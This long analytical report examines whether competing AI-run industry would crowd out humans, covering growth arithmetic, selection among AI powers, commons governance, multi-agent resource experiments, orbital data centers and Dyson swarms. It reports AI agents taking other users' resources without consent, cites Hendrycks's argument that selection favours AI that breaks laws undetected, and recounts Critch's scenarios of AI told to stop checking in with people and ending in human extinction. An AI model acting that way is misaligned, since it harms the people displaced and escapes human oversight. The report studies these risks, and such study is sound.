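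Computers could in principle avoid this limit by running reversible calculations, so that they rarely erase anything. Nobody has built a large reversible computer, and one would have to run slowly to save energy. Better software could also extend growth by getting more value from each calculation. No one knows how far that could go, but the 23-fold improvement in Google's models within a year suggests there was still plenty of waste to remove.

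But even if the AI economy could grow within a fixed set of data centers, owners would still have reason to build more. If covering another hectare with solar panels still added to profits, an owner could do that as well as improve the software. Under a legal limit on land or energy use, owners could grow only by becoming more efficient. Haberl and colleagues similarly call for strictly enforced limits on total resource use in present economies, alongside better efficiency.

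## Whether competition among many AI systems selects for fast expansion

Some AI systems and their owners might choose to grow slowly, for instance to leave people more land or give them more of what the machines make. But those that grew fast would soon own most of the industry. Several writers conclude that whoever expands fastest would come to control a world of many competing AI powers, even if most of the powers started with other aims.

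### How unequal growth changes shares

If two groups double every T₁ and T₂ years, the ratio of their sizes after t years is

ratio = starting ratio × 2^(t ÷ T₁ − t ÷ T₂)

In Binder's estimates, an automated economy that reinvests everything doubles every 12 months, and one that reinvests only half doubles every 20. Suppose two such groups start out equal. In ten years the fast group doubles ten times and the restrained group six times:

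2^10 ÷ 2^6 = 1,024 ÷ 64 = 16

The restrained group then has one part in 17 of the total, or about 6 percent.

| Years | Size of the fast group | Size of the restrained group | Restrained group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 20 percent |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 6 percent |
| 20 | About 1 million | 4,096 | 0.4 percent |

Even if the restrained group began with 90 percent of industry, the fast group would overtake it in about eight years. The world economy's growth would also speed up without anyone changing their behavior. If the two groups started with equal shares, the economy would at first grow at a rate that doubles it every 15 months. After ten years, the doubling time would be close to the fast group's 12 months.

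The restrained group is 64 times richer after ten years than at the start, so having a small share is not harmful in itself. The group would suffer if the larger group outbid it for land or took the land by force. Binder thinks military power still depends on industrial capacity, and points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

If each group began with 10 terawatts of solar power, their panels would cover all of Earth's land after about nine years. The restrained group would still have about 8 percent of the total at that point. After that, a group could keep growing only by expanding into space, improving its technology, or taking resources from the other.

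### From star colonists to automated companies

The economist Robin Hanson studied what happens when competitors race for resources that nobody owns. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who settle at a star, build up their resources and launch "seeds", craft that can found new colonies at other stars. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so whoever arrives first keeps them. For each colony,

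new colonies = seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive the trip

Suppose one seed in 100 survives. A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds will found ten new colonies. A rival that launches as soon as it has 100 seeds will found only one, but sooner. If the rival's descendants do the same, they will reach the empty stars first. Hanson concludes that colonies at the front would launch so early that each founded only one more on average.

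This result requires colonists with varied or changeable values who act independently and keep expanding for a very long time. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The model does not cover planets where people already live, but it suggests that a race would be most wasteful where resources have no owner, as with most asteroids but not most farmland.

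The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) argues that selection could favor minds that only work over minds that spend time on friendship, art or play. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an extreme version of this argument, in which digital minds lose the ability to have conscious experiences because consciousness does not help them compete. If such minds displaced humans, the civilization that remained could be rich without anyone in it enjoying anything.

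Bostrom argued that in some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such an outcome. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) suggests that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could solve coordination problems that many independent powers could not. But a singleton would end the multipolar world and leave people entirely dependent on its goals.

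Assadi illustrates the selection argument with the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Nearly everyone eventually became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Most people would probably not have chosen this, but no one could choose for the whole world.

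Competition does not always have this effect. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive. They can do this because they are wealthy. Technology also changes so quickly that the practices best suited to one period have little time to spread before the next begins. Assadi warns that both the wealth and the rapid technological change could end if growth reached its limits.

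Andrew Critch's stories of a "production web" of automated companies show how competition could have similar effects without anything reproducing. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes three slower stories. In one, companies automate their managers first, in another they automate their engineers first, and in the third the banks adapt too. All three still end in human extinction, because companies and countries that hold back fall behind or copy the leaders.

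Critch compares the expansion to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, repairing one AI system or closing one company would not stop the expansion if others could take its place.

Paul Christiano has asked why companies would behave this way if their AI systems served their shareholders, who need food and air. Critch replied that each board might tell its AI to stop checking in with people because the checks slowed the company down, and that the boards would fail to agree to slow down together even though they would all prefer it. That is possible, but the stories do not explain why boards facing starvation would keep failing to agree.

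Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would also change AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires only that agents differ, that later agents keep some traits of earlier ones, and that some agents spread more than others. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to copy whichever AI agents perform best. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will often do better. For example, it might pump more groundwater than the law allows whenever the expected fine is smaller than the profit.

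Hendrycks concludes that making some AI systems safe would not be enough, because less scrupulous ones would outcompete them. Selection could also work quickly, since millions of generations of AI could pass within a human lifetime. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that an AI could behave selfishly toward humans without knowing what a human is. "Selfish" here means only that a trait expands AI's influence at people's expense.

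### Domestic and feral AI

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments where biology and economics could supply formal models. The criticism is fair. The formula for unequal growth shows how quickly a faster-growing agent would take over, but not whether an agent that breaks the law would grow faster. That depends on the size of the fines, the chance of getting caught and whether customers leave.

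Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, makes a different objection, based on a paper with Simon Friederich. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals, but dogs are mostly friendly because breeders decided which ones could reproduce. People similarly decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they want systems that follow instructions. Boudry points to aviation, a competitive industry that became much safer because passengers insisted on safety.

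But passengers pay for their own safety, whereas the buyers of cheap metal do not breathe the smelter's smoke. Even if every AI were perfectly domesticated, those buyers' choices would not favor one that kept the air clean for its neighbors.

Boudry agrees that superintelligent AIs could become dangerous if they competed in a truly Darwinian environment. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes this condition as AIs "reproducing autonomously and without human supervision". Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. AI therefore already helps build its successors, but people still decide which models to release.

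### Expanding first and acting on other values later

Selection for growth need not eliminate other values, because growth is useful for almost any long-term plan. Carl Shulman makes this argument on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), in response to Hanson. He compares "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy people, with "Locusts", who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

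The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do afterward. Shulman estimates that the instructions might take up a billionth of a probe's data storage and slow it by a trillionth. When the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days' travel at nearly the speed of light. This handicap would matter in an endless race, but the expansion of the universe limits how far either group can go.

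Computers can also copy instructions with almost no errors, so values don't have to drift as they do between human generations. *Space races* adds that if probes travel very long distances in one trip, few generations pass and there is less opportunity for selection.

Christiano made a more general version of the argument in 2013. He argued that whatever people or machines want for the distant future, they have reason to survive and save, so selection should favor patience more than selfishness. *Should we expect the future to be good* examines his premises and concludes that the long-run future is deeply uncertain.

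A commenter on Shulman's post, apparently Hanson, accepted the reasoning but said that the plan requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter suggested that the Eudaimonians might have to keep spending everything on defense after the expansion ended. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help, but rival powers on Earth would not have that protection.

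The patience argument has a larger gap when applied to people who live on Earth now. An AI that wants happy people to exist in a billion years can cover every field with solar panels today and create those people later, but an AI that cares about people already alive can't delay helping them, because they would starve during the expansion. The argument shows that kind values could survive competition, but people alive now also need the competitors to make an exception for them from the start.

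### What such an exception would do to growth

The restrained group in the first example loses its share because it gives half its output to consumption every year. Keeping people alive could take far less. By the earlier estimate, factory-made food for everyone would take about 0.15 percent of the power from solar panels on all of Earth's land. If a group with that much power diverted 0.15 percent of its output for ten years while doubling about once a year, it would end up only about 1 percent smaller than a rival that diverted nothing.

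The strength of selection also depends on whether sparing people delays growth once or slows it permanently. If two equal groups double every year and one waits once, for a month, its share falls from 50 percent to 48.6 percent and stays there. Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people alive would delay industry by less than a month therefore implies weak selection against sparing them, unless industry doubles much faster than once a year.

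Preserving people's farms and forests could put a power at a serious disadvantage while industry depends on Earth's land. Suppose two powers each hold half the land and cannot yet build much in space. If one leaves half its territory to people and the other leaves none, the first will have only a third of the world's industry once both have filled their available land. Its rival might then be strong enough to seize the rest.

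Powers that foresee this could agree that each will leave the same amount of land, so that none falls behind. Such an agreement would need enforcement, but a cheater would gain an advantage only gradually. If everyone had agreed to double only every 20 months and one power secretly doubled every 12, it would be about 7 percent larger than the others after three months and 32 percent larger after a year. If the others detected the cheating early, they would still be strong enough to respond.

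### Ostrom's conditions for sharing a commons

Communities have often managed a shared resource without a ruler and without racing to use it up. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a rule from 1517 let families send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Other communities in the book failed to agree and overused their fisheries or groundwater.

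Ostrom identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for the conditions. The right-hand column below applies each condition to AI powers that share Earth.

| Ostrom's condition | How well AI powers might meet it |
|---|---|
| The resource and its users have clear boundaries | Well for land, but poorly for air and for Earth's ability to shed heat |
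| Rules fit local conditions | Possible, but the rules would need constant revision if industry doubled every year |
| Most of those affected by the rules can help change them | Only if people without industrial power have a say |
| Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves | Easy for fields that satellites can see, harder for hidden factories and software |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated violations | Difficult if a violator can outgrow the others before penalties become severe |
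| Users can settle disputes cheaply | Possible, since AI systems could negotiate quickly |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | No higher authority would interfere, but none could help either |
| Large systems have several layers of organization | Possible, with local rules for rivers and global rules for heat |

AI powers might meet many of these conditions and still leave people without protection. The families in Törbel all needed grass the next summer, and Ostrom thought users were more likely to organize when they depended on the resource for much of their living. AI powers would depend on sites for solar panels and on air cool enough for their machines. They could govern those resources well for centuries while letting farmland and drinking water disappear, because none of them would need either.

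The third condition therefore matters most for people, because the same institutions could also protect farmland if people helped make the rules. Herders can learn from many summers of grazing before they settle on a rule, but AI powers whose industry doubled every year would have far less time.

### Experiments with AI agents that share resources

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues tested how AI agents share a scarce resource by having five of them fish in a simulated lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month doubled, up to that maximum, so the agents could catch 50 tons a month forever. Most of the models tested soon emptied the lake, and even the best one avoided collapse in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents that could talk to each other overfished less. These models are more than two years old, so the success rates are a poor guide to what newer agents would do.

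Greater ability alone may not solve the problem. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents competing for limited resources such as charging slots and found that more sophisticated agents can make the group worse off when the resource is scarce.

The largest recent comparison, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), tested up to five AI models in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, several users wanted more than a shared resource could provide, such as computing time, clinic appointments or places in a queue for software changes. In some runs, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message each other.

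The table gives results for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in three of the four settings. The scores for computing and software are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who gave up the slot.

| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
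|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, agents planned group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as to eat early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Most of these failures were not races to grab resources. When the group sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. But some models did take from others. Agents from OpenAI's GPT family and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it.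 A group can therefore become more productive while some of its members lose what they needed. Economic totals could likewise rise while people are displaced.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found that agents can also crowd onto one resource and leave another idle. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs per round after recovering from a failure, and server B could handle two. By the last round of one test nine jobs remained, so the number completed was

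min(requests to A, 6) + min(requests to B, 2)

In every run that explained how A could recover and showed evidence that it was working, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A. They finished six jobs and left B unused, but could have finished eight by splitting up between A and B. All five models in the study left some capacity unused. With two of the models, giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread out the requests and increased the number of jobs finished.

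These experiments are only weak evidence about whether competition selects for fast expansion. No agent in either 2026 study could build more machines, copy itself or drive a slower rival out of business. The runs were short, and the users were usually a handful of people who could have reached a compromise. Paliskara and colleagues also relied on AI models to judge whether agents had consented or made things up, and did not check those judgments against human ones.

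The studies are more informative about rules. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success among separate Opus 5 agents rose from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent. A team leader helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to meals and trips. The best remedy for meals and trips was software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages.

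Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that AI agents that share finite resources need deliberately designed institutions, because agents that each serve their own users well can still produce unsafe results together. In the clinic, the researchers could impose rules on every agent and wanted the patients to get care. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared systems outside the laboratory may have neither a leader nor such guidance.

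## Whether building in space would relieve Earth or harm it

Moving industry off the planet could spare land, water and air, because space has far more sunlight than Earth and no people living nearby. But launches and falling satellites pollute the atmosphere, and a large enough swarm of collectors around the Sun would change how much light and heat reach Earth.

### Data centers in orbit

In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies of US satellites, approved a plan by the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites that work as data centers. Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX must launch the first by 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors, gives 2028 as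 the earliest start.

The satellites of this project, Starmind, would be 70 to 75 meters across and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometers up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Each would have up to 150 kilowatts of computing power (Dexter, 2026, *Высота как у 7-этажного дома, 70 метров солнечных панелей*). They depend on SpaceX's Starship rocket, which first put satellites into orbit in September 2026 (Kennedy, 2026, *Is Starmind Realistic?*).

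Other companies have similar plans. Most of the details below come from *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026), and those about Starcloud's first chip come from The Next Web.

| Project | Planned satellites | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | Up to 1,000,000 | FCC approval in November 2026 |
| Starcloud | Up to 88,000 | FCC application; one powerful AI chip in orbit since November 2025 |
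| Blue Origin | 51,600 | FCC application |
| Adaspace (China) | 2,800 | First 12 launched in 2025 |
| Suncatcher (Google) | Clusters of about 81 | First launches proposed for 2027 |

A million satellites at 150 kilowatts each would use 150 gigawatts, nearly three times the average electricity use of all data centers in 2025 but less than 1 percent of the world's energy use. Binder's plastic-film panels could supply that power from about 3,750 square kilometers of land, an area equal to roughly 1/4,000 of the world's cropland. Starmind would therefore help people who live beside data centers more than it would help preserve the world's farmland.

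The main attraction of orbit is steady sunlight. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Suncatcher proposal, which would keep satellites above the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. A panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth.

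Cooling takes no water, but it isn't easy. Space has no air to carry heat away, so satellites have to radiate all of it. A flat radiator at 60 °C (333 kelvins) that emits 90 percent as well as a perfect one sheds, from its two faces,

2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴ ≈ 1,250 watts per square meter

A 150-kilowatt satellite would need at least 120 square meters of radiator, and more if sunlight or heat from Earth reached the radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by spreading the chips across the solar panels.

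Google's chips also tolerated radiation well. Their memory began to malfunction only after almost three times the dose they would receive in five years.

Launch prices are a larger obstacle. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching the hardware for one AI chip would cost about $74,000 on SpaceX's older Falcon 9 rocket and $1,600 at Starship's long-term target price. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX flew Starship around 180 times a year. Launching a satellite would then cost $810 to $7,500 per kilowatt for each year of its life, compared with $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity at a US data center.

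That comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, but also the cost of buildings, cooling and electrical equipment on the ground, which *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. SpaceX warned investors that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", Reuters reported, although US law requires companies to list such risks.

### What launches and re-entries do to the air

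Satellites in low orbits typically last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere. In 2023 Murphy and colleagues reported that about a tenth of the larger sulfuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft. Aluminum burns to form aluminum oxide, and chlorine compounds react on its surface to produce gases that destroy ozone. These reactions do not use up the oxide, so one particle can keep promoting them for years.

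Ferreira and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide when it burns up in the atmosphere, and that the oxide could take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer. In 2025 Maloney and colleagues modeled the effect of releasing 10,000 tonnes of the oxide a year. In their model, this changed temperatures in parts of the middle and upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C and weakened the winds that circle the South Pole.

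Starmind could exceed that amount. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has suggested a ratio of 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). A 150-kilowatt satellite would then weigh about 1.5 tonnes. If SpaceX replaced a fifth of the million satellites each year and they left as much oxide per kilogram as Ferreira's example, the total would be

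200,000 × 1.5 × (30 ÷ 250) = 36,000 tonnes a year

This is more than three times what Maloney and colleagues modeled. The real figure could be much lower if the satellites contained little aluminum, or higher if they weighed more than Musk's ratio implies.

Replacing 300,000 tonnes of satellites a year would also take about 3,000 Starship launches carrying 100 tonnes each, or about eight launches a day. CSE, a group that opposed the license, warned of soot from "nearly daily launches", which looks like an underestimate of the launch rate. Revell and colleagues found in 2025 that about 2,000 launches a year, by a mix of rockets, would thin the ozone layer by 0.3 percent on average and by nearly 4 percent over Antarctica in spring. The ozone layer is now about 3 percent thicker than its planetary boundary, so the average loss would use up about a tenth of that margin.

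Much of the modeled damage came from chlorine in solid rocket fuel, which Starship doesn't use. But Starship burns far more fuel than most rockets, and scientists have few measurements of soot from methane engines like Starship's. The likely harm is more ultraviolet light reaching the ground and altered winds, which would be far from enough to make Earth unlivable.

This pollution is an externality that no US agency has clearly taken charge of. The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. It had already voted to exempt satellite licenses from environmental review, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). SpaceX (2026) promised to study the atmospheric effects, launch in phases and adjust if necessary, but urged the FCC to reject a formal review. The Secure World Foundation, which works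 on the sustainable use of space, wanted the FCC to make each phase depend on demonstrated performance, which would have turned SpaceX's promise into a requirement.

Collisions in orbit could also push computing back to the ground, ending the relief for Earth. Marcy calculates that a one-kilogram fragment can strike a satellite with about 50 million joules of energy. Each collision makes more fragments, and a chain of collisions could make the most useful orbits too dangerous to use.

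### Taking Mercury apart

SpaceX described Starmind to the FCC (2026) as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the Sun's full power. An industry that already used all the sunlight reaching Earth would have to double about 31 more times to reach that level. At 15 percent growth a year, that would take 143 years by the formula Nachtrieb and Smith use.

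*Eternity in Six Hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a faster way to build a Dyson swarm, with the planet Mercury as raw material. Mercury has weak gravity, plenty of metal and about seven times as much sunlight per square meter as Earth. Robots would use power from an initial square kilometer of solar collectors to dig up rock, make more collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The added power would let them dig faster.

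Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching material, and that half of Mercury is usable. They also allow five years to turn rock into working collectors. On these assumptions, robots would take Mercury apart in 31 years and do most of the work in the last four.

The earlier formula for growth with delays gives a similar answer. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at its distance from the Sun, comes to about 4 kilograms per square meter. Lifting that much off Mercury takes 35 million joules, which one square meter of collector could supply in 1.4 days. With no delay, the equipment would therefore grow at a rate k of about 270 per year. With a delay L of five years, the growth rate g satisfies

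g = 270 × e^(−5g), so g ≈ 1.1 per year

The swarm would double every seven or eight months and need 55 doublings, or about 35 years. Nearly all of that time comes from the assumed five-year delay, and with a one-year delay the swarm would take about nine years. The estimate shows that energy would not be the main limit, but the five years is a guess about mines and factories that nobody has built on another planet.

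### How a swarm would darken or heat Earth

Collectors inside Earth's orbit can block its sunlight. Builders could leave a gap, but it would have to be large because the Sun is over 100 times as wide as Earth. At Mercury's distance, the light on its way to Earth fills a circle about 860,000 kilometers across. A gap that size would take up 14 millionths of the swarm's area, some 30,000 times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. A second layer of collectors farther out could catch most of the light that came through the gap but missed Earth.

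The gap would also have to follow Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun every 88 days, so one orbiting in the same plane as Earth would pass between Earth and the Sun every 116 days. Each time, it would have to turn edge-on for about six and a half hours to let the sunlight through.

Blocking sunlight would not necessarily freeze Earth, because the collectors would turn the light into heat and radiate it as infrared. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, as much energy would reach Earth as before, about 340 watts per square meter of its surface. Earth would absorb nearly all of it and settle at roughly

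(340 ÷ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4) ≈ 278 kelvins, or 5 °C

Earth would be completely dark and about 10 °C colder than today, assuming that greenhouse gases would add no warmth because they would absorb infrared on its way in as well as out. Plants cannot grow on infrared, so every outdoor crop would die.

A partial swarm could also do serious harm, depending on where its collectors were. If they caught 1 percent of the Sun's light but all stayed within 7 degrees of Earth's orbital plane, they would dim Earth's sunlight by about 8 percent. At the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's robots, a swarm would grow from catching 1 percent of the Sun's light to catching all of it in about four years.

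Collectors outside Earth's orbit would cast no shadow on Earth, but their heat would still reach it. Ian Marius Peters's *The Photovoltaic Dyson Sphere* (2025) considers silicon solar panels at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Silicon works poorly when hot, and a black panel would be about −46 °C there, compared with about 260 °C at Mercury's distance. Peters estimates that a partial sphere of these panels could supply power equal to about 4 percent of the Sun's output and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

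A simple check shows that the warming depends on what the 4 percent measures. Sunlight at that distance delivers about 300 watts per square meter. If the panels radiate equally from both faces, half of that power goes inward, so Earth receives about 150 watts per square meter multiplied by the share of the sky the panels fill.

| Share of sunlight the panels catch | Heat reaching Earth (watts per square meter) | Warming by the simple equation (°C) |
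|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 6 | 1.8 |
| 20 percent | 30 | 9 |
| 100 percent | At least 300 | At least 65 |

Peters's temperature is reasonable if the panels catch 4 percent of the sunlight. But panels with an efficiency of 20 percent would have to catch 20 percent of the sunlight to turn 4 percent of it into electricity, and Earth would then warm by about 9 °C. To keep the warming below 3 °C, the panels would have to send at least five-sixths of their heat outward, perhaps with a coating that absorbs sunlight but emits little infrared. The simple equation also leaves out climate feedbacks, which could make even the case in the first row dangerous.

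The inside of a complete sphere would heat up until the outer surface released as much heat as the Sun supplied. To keep people alive on Earth, an AI would therefore have to leave a gap for sunlight and control where the swarm's heat went.

### Whether industry would use Earth first

Musk predicted in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI to start with the resources closest to it.

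The energy needed for launch gives industry little reason to stay on Earth. Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, or about 550 million joules per kilogram of payload. A satellite that produced 100 kilowatts per tonne would take about two months to generate as much energy as its launch used.

Building on Earth is cheaper at first. At $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of such satellites would cost $2,000. Binder's plastic film would weigh about 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt, not counting batteries, and would not have to be launched. Building in orbit becomes more competitive when land, grid connections or permits are scarce.

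The number of launches is a harder limit. Matching the world's 20 terawatts of power use with satellites of this kind would take 200 million tonnes, or two million Starship launches. Musk's long-term goal is to launch one terawatt a year, a twentieth of that capacity. Space could therefore absorb most industrial growth only after factories there could build more factories from local material.

Those factories would start out much smaller than Earth's industry. The table shows how many times each would have to double to reach 5,500 terawatts, about as much power as ordinary solar panels would supply if they covered all of Earth's land.

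| Starting point | Power (terawatts) | Doublings to 5,500 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Industry on Earth | 20 | 8 |
| One million tonnes of equipment in space | 0.1 | 16 |
| One 100-tonne factory on the Moon | 0.00001 | 29 |

The last two rows assume 100 kilowatts per tonne. If both industries doubled every year, Earth's land would be full about eight years before even the million-tonne industry in space reached the same size. To catch up by the time the land was full, the space industry would have to double twice as fast. Constant sunlight would help, but early factories in space would probably still need chips from Earth. Industry on Earth would also build the rockets, so an AI in a hurry to reach space would have a reason to expand on Earth first.

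Without limits on land use, industry would probably cover much of Earth before building in space offered much relief. SpaceX's prospectus describes building AI computers "starting on Earth with the goal of extending to space".

Laws could send some industry into space earlier by making expansion on Earth slower or more expensive. New data centers in the United States and Europe already wait five to eight years for a grid connection, according to Space Insider, and *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* lists permit delays and environmental opposition among the reasons to move to orbit. Limits on the use of farmland and water could add to this pressure, though people would also need limits on rocket pollution and on where a swarm could block sunlight or send its heat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work on property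 rules for space before AI speeds up technological change, because a race for resources there could begin before governments had agreed on any rules.

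## When humans protected wildlife, and what carries over to humans

For thousands of years, humans have been the stronger side in a conflict with wild animals over land, water and clean air. They have taken much of what the animals need, mostly without wishing them harm, but they have also made sacrifices to rescue some species. These rescues are probably the best evidence about when a powerful group protects a weaker one.

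### What wild animals have lost

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) roughly estimate in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that wild land mammals together weigh about a seventh of what they did before humans spread around the world. The total mass of marine mammals has fallen by about four-fifths, mainly because of whaling. Meanwhile, the total mass of all mammals rose about fourfold as people and their livestock multiplied.

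Wild mammals now make up about 4 percent of the mass of all mammals by these figures, or 5 percent in a later revision described in Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). This share mostly reflects the growth in livestock and people, though it is often taken as a measure of loss. In 1850 wild land mammals weighed perhaps 50 million tonnes, a fifth of the total for land mammals. They now weigh about 20 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. Even if they still weighed 50 million, their share would have fallen below 5 percent.

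The loss since 1850 is therefore about 60 percent. It could be larger, because the researchers assumed no change in species that lack old records, as Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports.

In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) compared the causes of biodiversity loss for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. They used 163 studies that each compared at least two causes. Changes in the use of land and sea, mostly for crops and livestock, were the largest cause overall. Direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging, ranked second, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the oceans, direct exploitation ranked first.

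Displacement is therefore only part of the harm humans have done to wildlife. A deer that loses its forest to maize is in the position of the starving people in Critch and Tsimerman's story. But humans also killed whales for their oil, which is closer to Soares's example of an AI that burns living things as fuel.

### How to read a population index

ZSL's *Living Planet Index* reports an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022 across 35,803 monitored populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. The index averages the percentage changes in these populations, but news reports often present the result as a loss of around 70 percent of the world's wildlife.

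Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) explains the difference with two populations of black rhinos. Between 1980 and 2017, Tanzania's fell from 3,795 to 160, or 4.2 percent of its former size, while Botswana's grew from 30 to 50, or 167 percent. The index uses a geometric mean, which for two populations is the square root of the product:

√(0.042 × 1.67) ≈ 0.26

The index shows an average decline of 74 percent, though the two countries together lost 95 percent of their rhinos. If the large population had grown by 67 percent and the small one had collapsed, the index would have shown the same decline while the total number of rhinos rose.

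About half of the populations in the index are stable or growing. Excluding populations with less than ten years of data reduces the average decline from 73 to about 40 percent. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, call the index misleading and expect it to harm conservation. McRae, Marconi and colleagues (2025) defend its method of calculation and warn that dropping short records would make its coverage more uneven. An average decline of 40 percent would still be serious, but neither figure measures how many animals have died.

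### How often conservation works

Population trends can't show whether protection works, because a protected species may decline and still do better than it would have without help. *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) therefore used only studies that compared conservation with an estimate of what would have happened without it. It included 186 such studies, containing 665 trials.

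| Result of conservation | Share of trials (percent) |
|---|---|
| Biodiversity improved, and did better than with no action | 45.4 |
| It declined, but more slowly than with no action | 20.6 |
| No difference | 1.8 |
| It improved, but less than with no action | 11.6 |
| It declined, and did worse than with no action | 20.6 |

Conservation helped in two-thirds of the trials, though in a fifth of them it only slowed the decline. Half the studies came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, so the success rate may differ in poorer countries.

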